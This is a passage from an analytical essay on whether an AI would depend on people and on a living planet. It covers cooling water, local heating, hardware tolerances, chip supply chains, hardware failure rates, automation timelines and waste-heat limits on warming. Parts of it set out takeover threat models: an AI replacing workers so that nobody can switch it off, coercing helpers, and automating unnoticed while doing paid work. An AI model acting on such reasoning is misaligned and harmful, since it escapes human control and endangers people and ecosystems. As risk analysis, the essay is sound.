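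Refrigerating the chip wouldn't get an AI around this limit. If the chip runs at T₁ and the outside air is at a higher temperature T₂, erasing a bit releases at least kT₁ ln 2 of heat, and pumping that heat into the warmer air takes at least k(T₂ − T₁) ln 2 of work. The total is kT₂ ln 2, the same minimum as for a chip running at the outside temperature. Only cooler surroundings lower the minimum. Deep space, at about 3 K, would lower it a hundredfold, far more than any climate on Earth could.

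The Landauer limit hardly matters to present-day computers, because switching one logic gate in a modern chip takes tens of thousands of times more energy than the limit, mostly to charge and discharge tiny wires. An AI that wanted to compute with less energy would gain far more from better chips than from a colder planet. It might also use reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

### Water

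Data centres that use cooling towers depend more directly on the living world, because the towers evaporate fresh water. According to NVIDIA, a conventional system uses about 2.6 million gallons (10 million litres) per megawatt each year.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres in the United States consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, around a thirtieth of what the country's golf courses use. The power plants that supplied them consumed roughly 800 billion litres more, including evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. An AI would therefore probably save more water by switching from steam-driven power plants to solar panels or wind turbines than by redesigning its computers' cooling.

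Forecasts for the world are much higher. Munis reports a United Nations prediction that, by around 2030, AI could use enough water to meet the yearly needs of 1.3 billion people. Unless "needs" means only drinking water, this figure must include a lot of water used outside data centres, such as at power plants. If data centres together used the 950 terawatt-hours that the IEA projects for 2030 and shed all their heat by evaporation, they would need about 1.4 trillion litres. That is around 3 litres a day for each of the 1.3 billion people, which is enough to drink but not to wash or cook with.

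Shortages are local, however, and developers often build data centres where water is already scarce. Phoenix is one of the largest data-centre markets in the United States, and OpenAI and its partners chose Abu Dhabi, where summer days regularly pass 40 °C, for one of their biggest sites. Land, electricity and permits usually matter more to developers than mild weather. Cooling towers also work well in dry heat, provided they have enough water. Singapore is cooler than either place, but its humidity makes evaporative cooling less effective.

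NVIDIA says its new design can cut water use to nearly nothing in favourable climates. Microsoft announced in 2024 that its new data centres would not evaporate water for cooling. It expects this to save over 125 million litres a year at each one. Chien told Munis that using no water is unrealistic but that liquid cooling will greatly reduce water use, although the systems are expensive. In hot places, operators who don't use evaporation may have to run chillers more often and use more electricity.

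These designs should reduce data centres' demand for local water, but they would also weaken the shared-conditions argument, because an AI that fills a sealed loop once and cools it with fans no longer depends on a flowing river. Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, warn that companies tend to use efficiency gains to grow, so total consumption keeps rising. An AI would have the same incentive, since more efficient cooling makes each additional computer more worthwhile.

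### Warming around data centres

In 2026 a team led by the University of Cambridge reported that data centres were warming the land around them. Andrea Marinoni and colleagues compared the locations of more than 6,000 data centres with 20 years of temperature readings from remote sensors, according to CP24's *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centres* (2026). They chose sites away from dense cities, where other buildings and traffic would have affected the readings. Fortune (2026) reported an average rise of about 2 °C and a maximum of about 9 °C. The researchers calculated that the effect reached about 10 kilometres from a site and that up to 343 million people lived within that distance.

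The readings are of the land surface, including roofs and car parks. These get much hotter in the sun than the grass or crops they replaced, whether or not the buildings contain computers. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, notes that the analysis only implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat. The writer Andy Masley calculates that exhaust heat could explain at most 3 per cent of the warming. He thinks the study mainly detected hot buildings, and that the undeveloped land around them stayed at the same temperature.

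A simple calculation supports Masley on the exhaust heat. If the heat from a conventional 25-megawatt data centre spread over a circle 10 kilometres in radius, it would add about 0.08 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 240 from sunlight. Even a one-gigawatt data centre would add about 3 watts per square metre over the same area, which might warm it by a few tenths of a degree.

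A large data centre could heat its surroundings considerably. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle covers about 1,200 acres (4.9 square kilometres) of former farmland, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). At full power, including cooling and other overheads, it would release about 250 watts per square metre of its land, as much as Earth absorbs from the Sun per square metre on average. Air temperatures measured near data centres would be more informative than satellite readings of roofs. *Study Finds Data Center Development Correlated with Heat Island Effects*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, lists what it calls the first such field measurements, which found neighbourhoods up to 2.2 °C warmer.

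Local warming of a degree or two is unpleasant for people who live near a data centre, and dangerous for some of them in a heatwave. It has little effect on the data centre itself, which can put its air intakes upwind. So an AI would have little reason of its own to prevent this harm.

### What people, crops and hardware can tolerate

A star's habitable zone is the range of orbits in which a planet could have liquid water. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, propose a broader category, computational zones, where computation of any kind can happen, in cells or in silicon. These zones are limited by the capacity to compute, the supply of energy and the material that does the computing. Liquid water matters only for some kinds of computer, including living ones.

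The table compares people and major crops with ordinary computers. All figures are approximate. The radiation figures are for a single large dose, measured in gray (joules of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram).

| | People | Crops | Computer hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Overheat at wet-bulb temperatures of 31–35 °C | Wheat, maize and rice set less grain if flowering plants get hotter than about 30–35 °C | 5–45 °C air for the most tolerant standard servers; coolant at 45 °C or more |
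| Humidity | Dry air is safe with enough to drink; humid heat is not | Dry air wilts leaves; damp air encourages fungi | About 8–80% for most servers, without condensation |
| Oxygen | Normally 21% of the air; people faint at around 10% | Roots and seeds need it | None |
| Salt | Drinking water should have less than about 1 gram per litre | Maize yields start to fall at about 1 gram per litre of soil water | Salt corrodes exposed circuits, but seawater can cool sealed ones |
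| Dust | Fine dust damages lungs and hearts | Coated leaves grow less | Needs filters or sealed cases; dust also dims solar panels |
| Radiation | 4–5 gray kills about half of people without treatment | Tens to hundreds of gray kill most crops | Many ordinary chips survive tens of gray or more, but single particles can corrupt data |

Hardware tolerates most of these conditions better than people do, but sulphurous gases corrode copper and silver at concentrations that people may notice only as a bad smell. ASHRAE therefore recommends drier air for servers in polluted places. An AI with air-cooled equipment would share people's interest in keeping such gases, salt spray and dust out of the air. It would have no similar reason to limit carbon monoxide, which can kill a person at a concentration of about 0.1 per cent, or lead and mercury in the soil.

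Hardware is also easy to enclose. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen and left it on the seabed off the Orkney Islands for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. Microsoft's engineers suspected that it helped to have no oxygen, no moisture and no people bumping into things.

People can live in sealed containers too, as submarine crews do, but they have to bring their food and make their oxygen. Farms and forests are far too large to seal. An AI could protect its servers from some changes in the atmosphere by sealing them, but most living things would have no shelter from those changes.

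### Chip factories make their own weather

Making computer chips requires more tightly controlled conditions than running them. A speck of dust too small to see can ruin a circuit, so chip factories filter their air until it is thousands of times cleaner than outdoor air. They hold the temperature near 21 °C, often to within a fraction of a degree, and keep the humidity almost constant. A large factory can use tens of millions of litres of water a day, and it purifies much of this until almost nothing but water remains.

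Factories produce these conditions indoors, in places as different as rainy Taiwan and the desert north of Phoenix, so an AI would not need a very clean planet to run them. Dirtier outside air would clog the filters sooner and dirtier water would take more energy to purify, but neither would usually stop production.

Chip factories also show that machines do not need a poisonous environment. Some steps take place at around 1,000 °C or use gases such as arsine, which is lethal in tiny amounts, but these steps happen inside sealed equipment. Technicians can breathe the air in the same room, and they wear full-body suits to protect the chips from their skin and hair.

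Factories clean their exhaust partly because people live and work nearby and the law requires it. An AI that had replaced the technicians would need to keep corrosive gases away from its own equipment, but it could vent gases that harm only living things. Some of the gases used to etch chips also trap thousands of times more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide. Destroying them takes resources, and an AI would do so only if the warming hurt its own operations enough.

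### Would machines slowly make the Earth toxic?

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the researcher Remmelt Ellen think indifference to life is not the only reason machines would conflict with it. They argue that any machinery able to maintain itself would gradually change the planet to suit its own materials, eventually killing all life. They call this substrate-needs convergence. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen applies the argument to a fully automated economy that no longer needs human workers to maintain or replace its parts. Landry estimates that extinction would take less than 500 years.

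Unlike instrumental convergence, this argument does not depend on the AI's goals. Machines wear out, so the system has to keep making new ones, and these vary as the system learns, repairs and upgrades itself. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more copies being made, so they spread, much as successful organisms do, whether or not anybody planned it. Landry and Ellen argue that no control system could detect and correct all of these effects, so even an AI built to protect people would end up changing the planet in ways that favour its machines.

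Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps, without endorsing it. The seventh is that silicon machines and carbon-based life have fundamentally incompatible physical needs. The evidence for this comes mostly from manufacturing. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, says that silicon-based reactions generally happen at 500 to 3,000 °C and carbon-based ones at much lower temperatures. It adds that machines are best built in heat and run in cold, and are better off without oxygen because it causes rust.

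The tolerances in the table don't support Ellen's claim that standardised hardware would not only withstand but "need" a far wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do. A server that works at 5 °C and at 45 °C also works at 20 °C, so it can withstand a wide range without needing one. Factories need high temperatures only inside their furnaces, and steelworks have long run furnaces at 1,500 °C in towns where people live.

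Ellen anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that machines can control temperature and pressure locally but calls the example misleading, because hardware would also need countless other conditions that no control system could keep track of. That may be so, but he would have to name some conditions that conflict with life and that a building could not supply. It also isn't obvious why natural selection among machines would favour changing the whole planet. A design that depends on altered air has to wait for the atmosphere to change, while one that works in ordinary air can spread immediately. When the atmosphere does change, rival designs benefit too.

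The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, so removing it could be very slow. If all the steel the world now makes each year rusted completely, using up the oxygen would take about 1.5 million years. Machines would have to produce rust some 3,000 times faster to finish within Landry's 500 years. They could instead keep oxygen out of a server hall by filling it with nitrogen, which would take an afternoon.

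Most of the published debate is about step five, the claim that no AI could have enough control to preserve its original values against these pressures. One commenter on Petillo's post objects that small errors need not build up, because engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates and a more intelligent system could use more backups and checks. Ellen agrees that computers can correct errors in stored data very reliably, but argues that this is much harder for machinery that keeps rewriting itself and interacting with the world. Another defender points out that a door panel blew off a Boeing airliner in flight even though earlier crashes had already led to closer scrutiny of the company. Petillo says that proving step five is beyond the scope of his post, and Ellen says that his own version leaves out the formal reasoning.

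The dispute over control matters most for an AI that is trying to protect life. An unaligned AI would have no such intention, and would correct its machines' side effects only where they interfered with its goals. But if Landry and Ellen are right, even an AI with modest aims would gradually be taken over by its fastest-growing parts. An AI that had wanted only to guard a statue might end up covering the surrounding country with factories.

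Petillo's argument about dependence is more persuasive. People have some hope of restraining their own industry because they suffer when it damages the environment, whereas an AI on a different substrate would lack that incentive. The argument requires only that machines tolerate conditions that living things do not. A growing factory might release mercury into a river, killing the fish as a side effect, because filtering out the mercury would take resources and releasing it would not harm the factory's machines.

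## How long would an AI depend on people, and so on what keeps people alive?

The strongest near-term version of the dependence argument is that hardware wears out, so an AI that wanted to keep running would need the technicians in its data centres, everyone who makes and powers its machines, and the farms, clean water and stable climate that keep those people alive. A factory that still employs people has the same kind of practical reason to keep mercury out of the river, because its workers may drink the water or eat the fish.

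Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that people are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". They expect that a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any mental task, would recognise this and try to preserve humanity. Before it could do without people, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data-centre construction and cable laying. A blog post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation led a team that looked for ways an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things an AI would need to do this, including the ability to carry on without human support.

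The argument applies only to an AI that cares about the future, as AI Impacts acknowledges. An AI whose only goal is to prove a theorem by Friday doesn't need power after that, while the AI that guards a statue needs it for centuries.

### From a server back to the mine

The processors in an AI server most likely come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, and produces its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. The circuits go on silicon wafers sliced from crystals grown in quartz crucibles. Much of the quartz pure enough for these crucibles comes from one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where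 a hurricane stopped production for weeks in 2024. The server also needs copper, which is mined in places such as Chile and refined to about 99.99 per cent purity.

People still work at every stage of this chain in 2026, although some stages are more automated than others.

| Stage | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Detect faults, move work to other servers | Replace parts, mend pumps and cables |
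| Power supply | Adjust output from second to second | Repair lines and turbines, deliver fuel, refuel reactors |
| Chip factory | Carry wafers between tools and process them | Service the tools, trace unexpected faults |
| Lithography machines | Polish and measure many of the parts | Assemble, align, install and repair them |
| Metal refining | Control temperatures and flows | Maintain furnaces, clear blockages |
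| Mines | Drive trucks and drills at some large sites | Handle explosives, repair vehicles, do most jobs at smaller sites |

Factory workers still far outnumber industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted 162 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2023, or about one for every 60. In South Korea, the most automated country, there was one for every ten. Staff in Perth supervise driverless trucks at Western Australian iron mines about 1,500 kilometres away, but mechanics still have to repair the trucks on site.

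Humanoid robots could in principle do many of the remaining jobs, because people designed most workplaces for human bodies. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agree that such robots exist but cannot yet replace human workers. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, because the robots' hands lack a human sense of touch and the robots break down too often. The robot maker Figure reported in 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during 11 months at a BMW factory, and that their forearms failed more often than any other component. This suggests that humanoids can do some factory work but that somebody has to repair them.

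Data centres probably come closest to running without people. Microsoft's seabed servers ran for two years without anyone touching them. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) cite a survey in which more than 70 per cent of data-centre outages were related to human error, so having fewer people might even reduce outages.

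Routine faults still need attention. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs, the type of processor that does most AI work, on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The average group of GPUs was down for about seven minutes a day. Many errors required an engineer to reset a GPU or restart the computer containing it, and one memory fault persisted for 17 days during testing because nobody was monitoring it. An AI could do the monitoring and most of the restarts itself, but it would need a person or a robot to replace a broken GPU.

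### How long would power and chips last without people?

If everyone vanished, most AI systems would lose power long before their chips wore out. When a reader of The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, asked about a zombie apocalypse, a power engineer who writes as Una estimated how long the electricity would last. At coal plants, an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, and many plants would shut down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines might hold their pressure for one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for a few days to a week, and hydroelectric plants for days or weeks. But each plant that fails makes it harder to balance supply and demand across the rest of the grid. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours.

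That estimate dates from the early 2000s, when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Coal now supplies about a sixth, but gas has replaced much of it, and gas plants also need a constant supply of fuel. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) likewise estimates that fossil-fuel plants would keep running for a day or less. Data centres often have backup generators, with enough fuel for at least a day or two, according to Practical Engineering (2022).

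An AI that prepared could keep the power on for much longer. Many of the early failures would happen because nobody was in the control room, and an AI with access to the controls could do the operators' work. Una considers a slower collapse in which operators have time to plan. Coal plants have about 45 to 60 days of fuel on site and might stretch it to six months by running at lower power. Nuclear plants could run for a year or more, but Mulhall and colleagues note that refuelling one takes hundreds of specialised workers. Solar panels need no fuel and often last 25 years or more, though their batteries and electronics typically last 10 to 15. An AI with its own solar farms might therefore have power for a decade with few repairs.

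Estimates of how long the chips would last vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Large cloud companies write off AI hardware over five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because of the pace of AI development, according to the filing reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Companies replace working chips because better ones are available, but an AI cut off from new chips could use its old ones until they broke. Fortune (2025) reports that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which NVIDIA launched in 2020. Tom's Hardware reports a life of only one to three years, but its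 source is an unnamed Google specialist whose identity it could not verify.

Records of actual failures are more informative. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running 128 second-hand GPUs, of a model launched in 2017, for a year. Eight components failed for good, or about six for every 100 GPUs, but only one of the eight was a GPU. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 newer GPUs, and faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. TrendForce puts this at about 9 per cent a year, although a restart can fix many such faults. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer, over nearly seven years. About 22 per cent failed in one of the two main ways. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM found much higher rates in its AI clusters, where 2 to 5 per cent of hardware failed each month.

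If a fraction f of the hardware fails in each period and nobody repairs it, the share still working after t periods is (1 − f)ᵗ. The table applies this to the different failure rates.

| Failure rate | Based on | Half has failed after | 90% has failed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | *DumpsterCluster* | 11 years | 36 years |
| 9% a year | Meta's training run | 7 years | 24 years |
| 2% a month | IBM, lower figure | 3 years | 9–10 years |
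| 5% a month | IBM, higher figure | 1 year | 4 years |

These are rough estimates. Technicians, or robots that could swap parts, could repair some of the failures in IBM's figures. But electronics fail more often as they age, and a data centre also needs working pumps, fans and transformers. An AI that had secured its own power supply might have roughly five to ten years to learn to make new chips, or longer if it switched off most of its computers and kept them as spares.

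The new chips would not have to be the most advanced. TSMC made the 2017 GPUs in *DumpsterCluster* without extreme-ultraviolet machines, and these GPUs can run a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). An AI could therefore avoid one of the most difficult links in the supply chain if it accepted slower chips that used more electricity. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that its author overlooks partial solutions like this. The AI would still need a chip factory and people or machines to run it.

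### When could machines do without people?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), presented as a rough research note, describes three stages in which AI could transform physical production.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output, that better-run companies could then triple it, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the number of manual workers. They suggest that these changes together might raise physical output about tenfold. An AI at this stage would still depend on people for almost all physical work.

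In the second stage, robots gradually replace the workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that made other machines, until together they could reproduce the whole network, so no single robot would need to be able to copy itself. The dependence on people ends when this machine economy no longer needs them for any essential job, including repairs. For example, if robots did 99 per cent of the work at a copper mine but could not clear a jammed crusher, the mine would still need someone who could. Once robots could do everything, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots might double in about a year.

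The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things much faster than large ones can. It would normally come after the AI had stopped needing people. But Cotra suggests that a very capable AI might skip most of the second stage by directing people and robots in a laboratory to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts this would happen quickly, and thinks it might take decades of research even with many intelligent AIs.

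Forecasts of when AI will stop depending on people differ widely. In January 2026 Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would be within ten. By self-sufficient she means that the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

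Lee's main evidence is that robots usually spread more slowly than people expect. Six years before their discussion, he saw small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, probably because of repairs, engineering work and low profits. Driverless taxis now work, but building enough of them and getting permission to run them is taking years. Cotra replies that there is much more money in automating chip production, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. That is a fair reply about profits, but it doesn't solve the problem of repairs. Robots can replace people only if each robot does more work in its lifetime than it takes to build it, maintain it and make its spare parts. A robot that needed a week of repairs after every week of work would fall far short, however good its software was.

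Cotra and Lee would both change their forecasts if humanoid robots improved much faster or slower than they expect. Lee would look at the robots' number, cost and ease of repair. Cotra also wants someone to work out how many people each stage of AI production needs and track how that number changes.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

An AI could depend on people for longer than the robots' abilities suggest, because much of what workers know is not in any manual. A technician may know from experience that one machine needs unusual settings in humid weather, or that a certain noise means a pump is about to fail. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. TSMC had a milder version of this problem in Arizona, where it delayed its first factory in 2023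 because of a shortage of skilled workers and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan.

Cotra gives two reasons why this might not hold AI back for long. Companies have a financial incentive to train AI systems on these skills while the workers are still there. A sufficiently capable AI could also learn by trial and error, as people do. The first reason seems stronger, because Davidson and Hadshar's first stage would produce the recordings that such training needs. Workers who wore cameras to get advice from an AI would also be showing it how to do their jobs. Hidden know-how would therefore protect people for longer if an AI tried to replace them suddenly than if it had already worked alongside them for ten years.

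### Who and what would an AI need to keep?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Lee thinks even an AI that made all the high-level decisions would need about that many to do physical work, partly because people would have to be in so many different places. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the United States would need 27 million workers (range 14 to 48 million) to provide food, water and other basic needs in an extreme pandemic. The lowest figure includes 5.7 million workers in food and agriculture.

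If an AI needed 50 million workers and supported another 100 million people in their families, those 150 million people would be less than 2 per cent of the world's population. At today's average of about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, they would need roughly 300,000 square kilometres, about the area of Italy. The AI could choose places where crops still grew well, so it might tolerate a change in climate that caused famine elsewhere. Wheat, rice and maize do not need insects to pollinate them, so the AI could feed its workers without protecting most wild species.

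An AI today would find it very hard to work out which people it needed. Chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars, which companies can afford because they sell to customers all over the world, and nobody has a complete list of the suppliers that such a factory relies on, directly or indirectly. An AI that let most of the economy collapse could discover too late that it had lost the only people who made some essential valve. Its dependence on people therefore gives it a reason, for now, to protect far more of them than just those who work on AI. That reason would weaken as it learned which jobs mattered and automated more of them.

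An AI that needed people could still treat them badly or take control from them. Cotra thinks AI systems might effectively take control of the world while they still relied on human labour. She warns that if they needed only a few thousand people, they might get by with willing helpers or people they had coerced. The comparison with oxygen-producing plants is less comforting than Richards and colleagues intend. People have always depended on plants, yet since the last ice age they have cleared about a third of the world's forests, largely for crops and livestock.

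Depending on people also gives an AI a reason to replace them, because workers can strike, fall ill in a pandemic or switch the machines off. An AI that wanted to guard a statue for a thousand years would be safer with robots that could do the same jobs, even if it had nothing against the workers. AI Impacts argues that an AI would first have to test whether it could run the whole supply chain, and that people would easily spot such tests. Richards and colleagues similarly describe each major step towards full automation as a chance for people to intervene.

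But an AI might not need to hide any of this. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their work because it will make production faster and cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar also expect huge incentives to automate, including cheap goods for everyone and military advantages for the countries that automate first. An AI that wanted to stop depending on people could simply do the work its customers were paying for. People could still intervene, but they would have to give up some of those benefits.

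## How much heat can Earth shed before life fails?

An AI with robots to do its mining, building and repairs could keep adding power plants and computers long after it stopped needing people. If it stayed on Earth, heat would eventually limit this growth, because the planet normally sheds extra heat only by getting hotter.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) calculates how much hotter waste heat would make a planet like Earth. The two astrophysicists wanted to know how long a technological civilisation could last there, but their equation also applies to an AI's machines.

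### The heat balance

A planet's temperature settles when its surface gains heat as fast as it loses it. Balbi and Lingam write this as

S(1 − A)/4 + εσT⁴/2 + Q = σT⁴

- S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,360 watts per square metre.
- A is the planet's albedo, 0.3.
- T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, now about 288 K (15 °C).
- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴.
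- ε is the share of the surface's infrared light that the atmosphere absorbs.
- Q is waste heat, in watts per square metre averaged over the whole planet.

The first term is absorbed sunlight. Earth intercepts sunlight over the area of a disc, but its spherical surface is four times as large, so the average over the surface is S/4. After reflection, 238 watts per square metre remain. The second term is the greenhouse effect. The atmosphere absorbs a share ε of the infrared light leaving the surface and sends half of it back down. The right-hand side is what the surface radiates.

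Moving the greenhouse term to the right gives

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

where τ = 1 − ε/2 is the share of the surface's infrared light that effectively escapes, about 0.61 for Earth today. Without waste heat, the planet would have some temperature T₀, for which S(1 − A)/4 = τσT₀⁴. Dividing one equation by the other leaves (T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S). With ΔT for the warming, T − T₀, this becomes

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1

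σ and τ cancel out, so we can use the formula without knowing how strong the greenhouse effect is. But the formula assumes that this strength stays the same as the planet warms.

Humanity uses about 0.04 watts of energy per square metre of the Earth's surface, which causes about 0.012 °C of warming according to the formula. Balbi and Lingam compare this energy use with the 2.7 watts per square metre trapped by greenhouse gases from human activity, which is nearly 70 times as much. Waste heat contributes negligibly to climate change today and would become a serious problem only if energy use grew hundreds of times larger.

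### From warming to terawatts

Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds. The lower one, 6 °C of warming, comes from computer models by the ecologists Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw (2018), in which species die out when others they depend on disappear. In these models, rapid warming of about that much could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. By the formula, 6 °C of warming would take about 20 watts per square metre, or 10,000 TW, which is 500 times humanity's energy use.

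The higher threshold is the moist greenhouse, at a surface temperature of around 330 K (57 °C), which is 42 °C warmer than now. Water vapour normally freezes out of the air as it rises, so very little reaches the upper atmosphere. On a planet this hot, much more reaches it, ultraviolet light splits the vapour, and the hydrogen escapes to space. The oceans would take hundreds of millions of years or longer to disappear, but forests and large animals would die out long before then. The formula gives a threshold of about 170 watts per square metre, or 88,000 TW. Climate model estimates of the temperature at which the moist greenhouse begins differ by about 10 °C in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 64,000 to 114,000 TW.

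*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) applies the same kind of balance to human survival. It sets the limit at 12 °C of warming, based on Sherwood and Huber's work on deadly humid heat, and finds that about 22,000 TW from fuels would cause that much. Warming of 7 °C, which might make parts of the tropics too hot for people, would take 12,000 TW.

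These estimates are probably too generous, because the greenhouse effect would not stay the same. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. Clouds change too, though scientists are less sure by how much. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, combines these effects with the extra infrared light that a warmer surface emits into a single figure, the net climate feedback. In the chapter *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* of its 2021 assessment, the panel estimates this figure at about 1.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.8. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies a value of 3.3.

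Earth has to warm almost three times as much as the simple formula suggests to shed the same extra heat. By the IPCC's figure, only about 7 watts per square metre of extra heat, or 3,500 TW in total, would warm Earth by 6 °C. At the most favourable end of the IPCC's range, it would take about 5,500 TW, a little over half of what the simple formula gives.

| Warming | Average surface temperature | Waste heat, simple formula | Waste heat, with IPCC feedback |
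|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 21 °C | 10,000 TW | 3,500 TW |
| 12 °C | 27 °C | 22,000 TW | 7,000 TW |
| 20 °C | 35 °C | 37,000 TW | 12,000 TW |
| 42 °C | 57 °C | 88,000 TW | 25,000 TW |

The bottom right-hand figure comes from applying the IPCC's estimate far beyond the few degrees it was meant for. The climate model that Haqq-Misra and Wolf used provides a rough check. In that model, if weathering responds weakly, the brightening Sun heats the planet past 65 °C in 1.87 billion years. Sunlight will by then be about 19 per cent stronger, which adds around 45 watts per square metre. About 23,000 TW of waste heat would add the same amount, so a moist greenhouse at 25,000 TW looks more plausible than one at 88,000 TW.

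Balbi and Lingam say their formula underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere. They tested it against climate simulations of the heat that the continental United States and western Europe might release in 2100. For 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gave 0.36 °C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They call this good agreement, but it isn't a demanding test, because wind carries heat out of a region, so the region warms less than the whole planet would if it were all heated at the same rate.

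The 6 °C threshold is also uncertain. About 50 million years ago, the planet was probably 10 to 15 °C warmer than now and full of life, but species had millions of years to adapt to that climate. Balbi and Lingam note that temperature changes of about 10 °C accompanied a couple of past mass extinctions. The speed of warming matters more than the temperature itself, and a machine economy that grew to thousands of terawatts in a century or two would heat the planet much faster than most natural changes did.

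### Where life fails and hardware keeps working

Today's most heat-tolerant AI servers can run on coolant at 45 °C, which a simple radiator with fans can supply in air of up to about 35 °C. With 6 °C of warming, the world's average temperature would be 21 °C, and these servers would rarely need any other cooling outside the hottest regions. With 12 °C of warming, humid heat would sometimes be lethal in most places where people now live, while the servers would need chillers more often but would still work.

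At 20 °C of warming, the average temperature would reach 35 °C, where the radiators start to fall short. An AI could then build nearer the poles, use chillers, or return to hotter coolant, like the 60 °C water in IBM's Aquasar. A moist greenhouse would be much harder on today's hardware. With air at 57 °C, radiators could supply coolant at perhaps 65 °C, and AI processors slow down at 85 to 105 °C, which leaves little room. Computers designed for the heat could probably still work.

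Between about 6 °C and at least 20 °C of warming, ecosystems could collapse while existing kinds of hardware kept running. On either set of figures in the table, 20 °C of warming takes more than three times as much waste heat as 6 °C. An AI that kept growing until its radiators stopped working would pass the threshold for biodiversity collapse long before then.

With 6 °C of warming, solar panels would lose about 2 per cent of their output, and rising seas would threaten ports and coastal factories. But growing from 20 TW to 3,500 TW would give an AI 175 times as much power, so one that cared only about proofs or statue-years would probably accept these losses.

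### Fuels and sunlight

So far, Q has stood for heat that the Sun did not supply, such as heat from coal, gas, fission and fusion. Power plants waste much of this heat, and the electricity they generate also becomes heat when someone uses it. In total, a nuclear plant typically produces about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity, so a limit of 3,500 TW of waste heat would allow only about 1,200 TW of electricity from nuclear plants.

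Writers disagree about how much solar power differs from other energy sources in the heat it adds to Earth. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat that already flows through the planet. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), by contrast, treats direct heating as a consequence of using energy from any source.

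Zhu and Zhu are right about wind. A turbine takes energy from moving air that friction would soon have turned into heat anyway. Solar panels are more complicated, because they absorb some light that the ground beneath them would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam express the extra heat as

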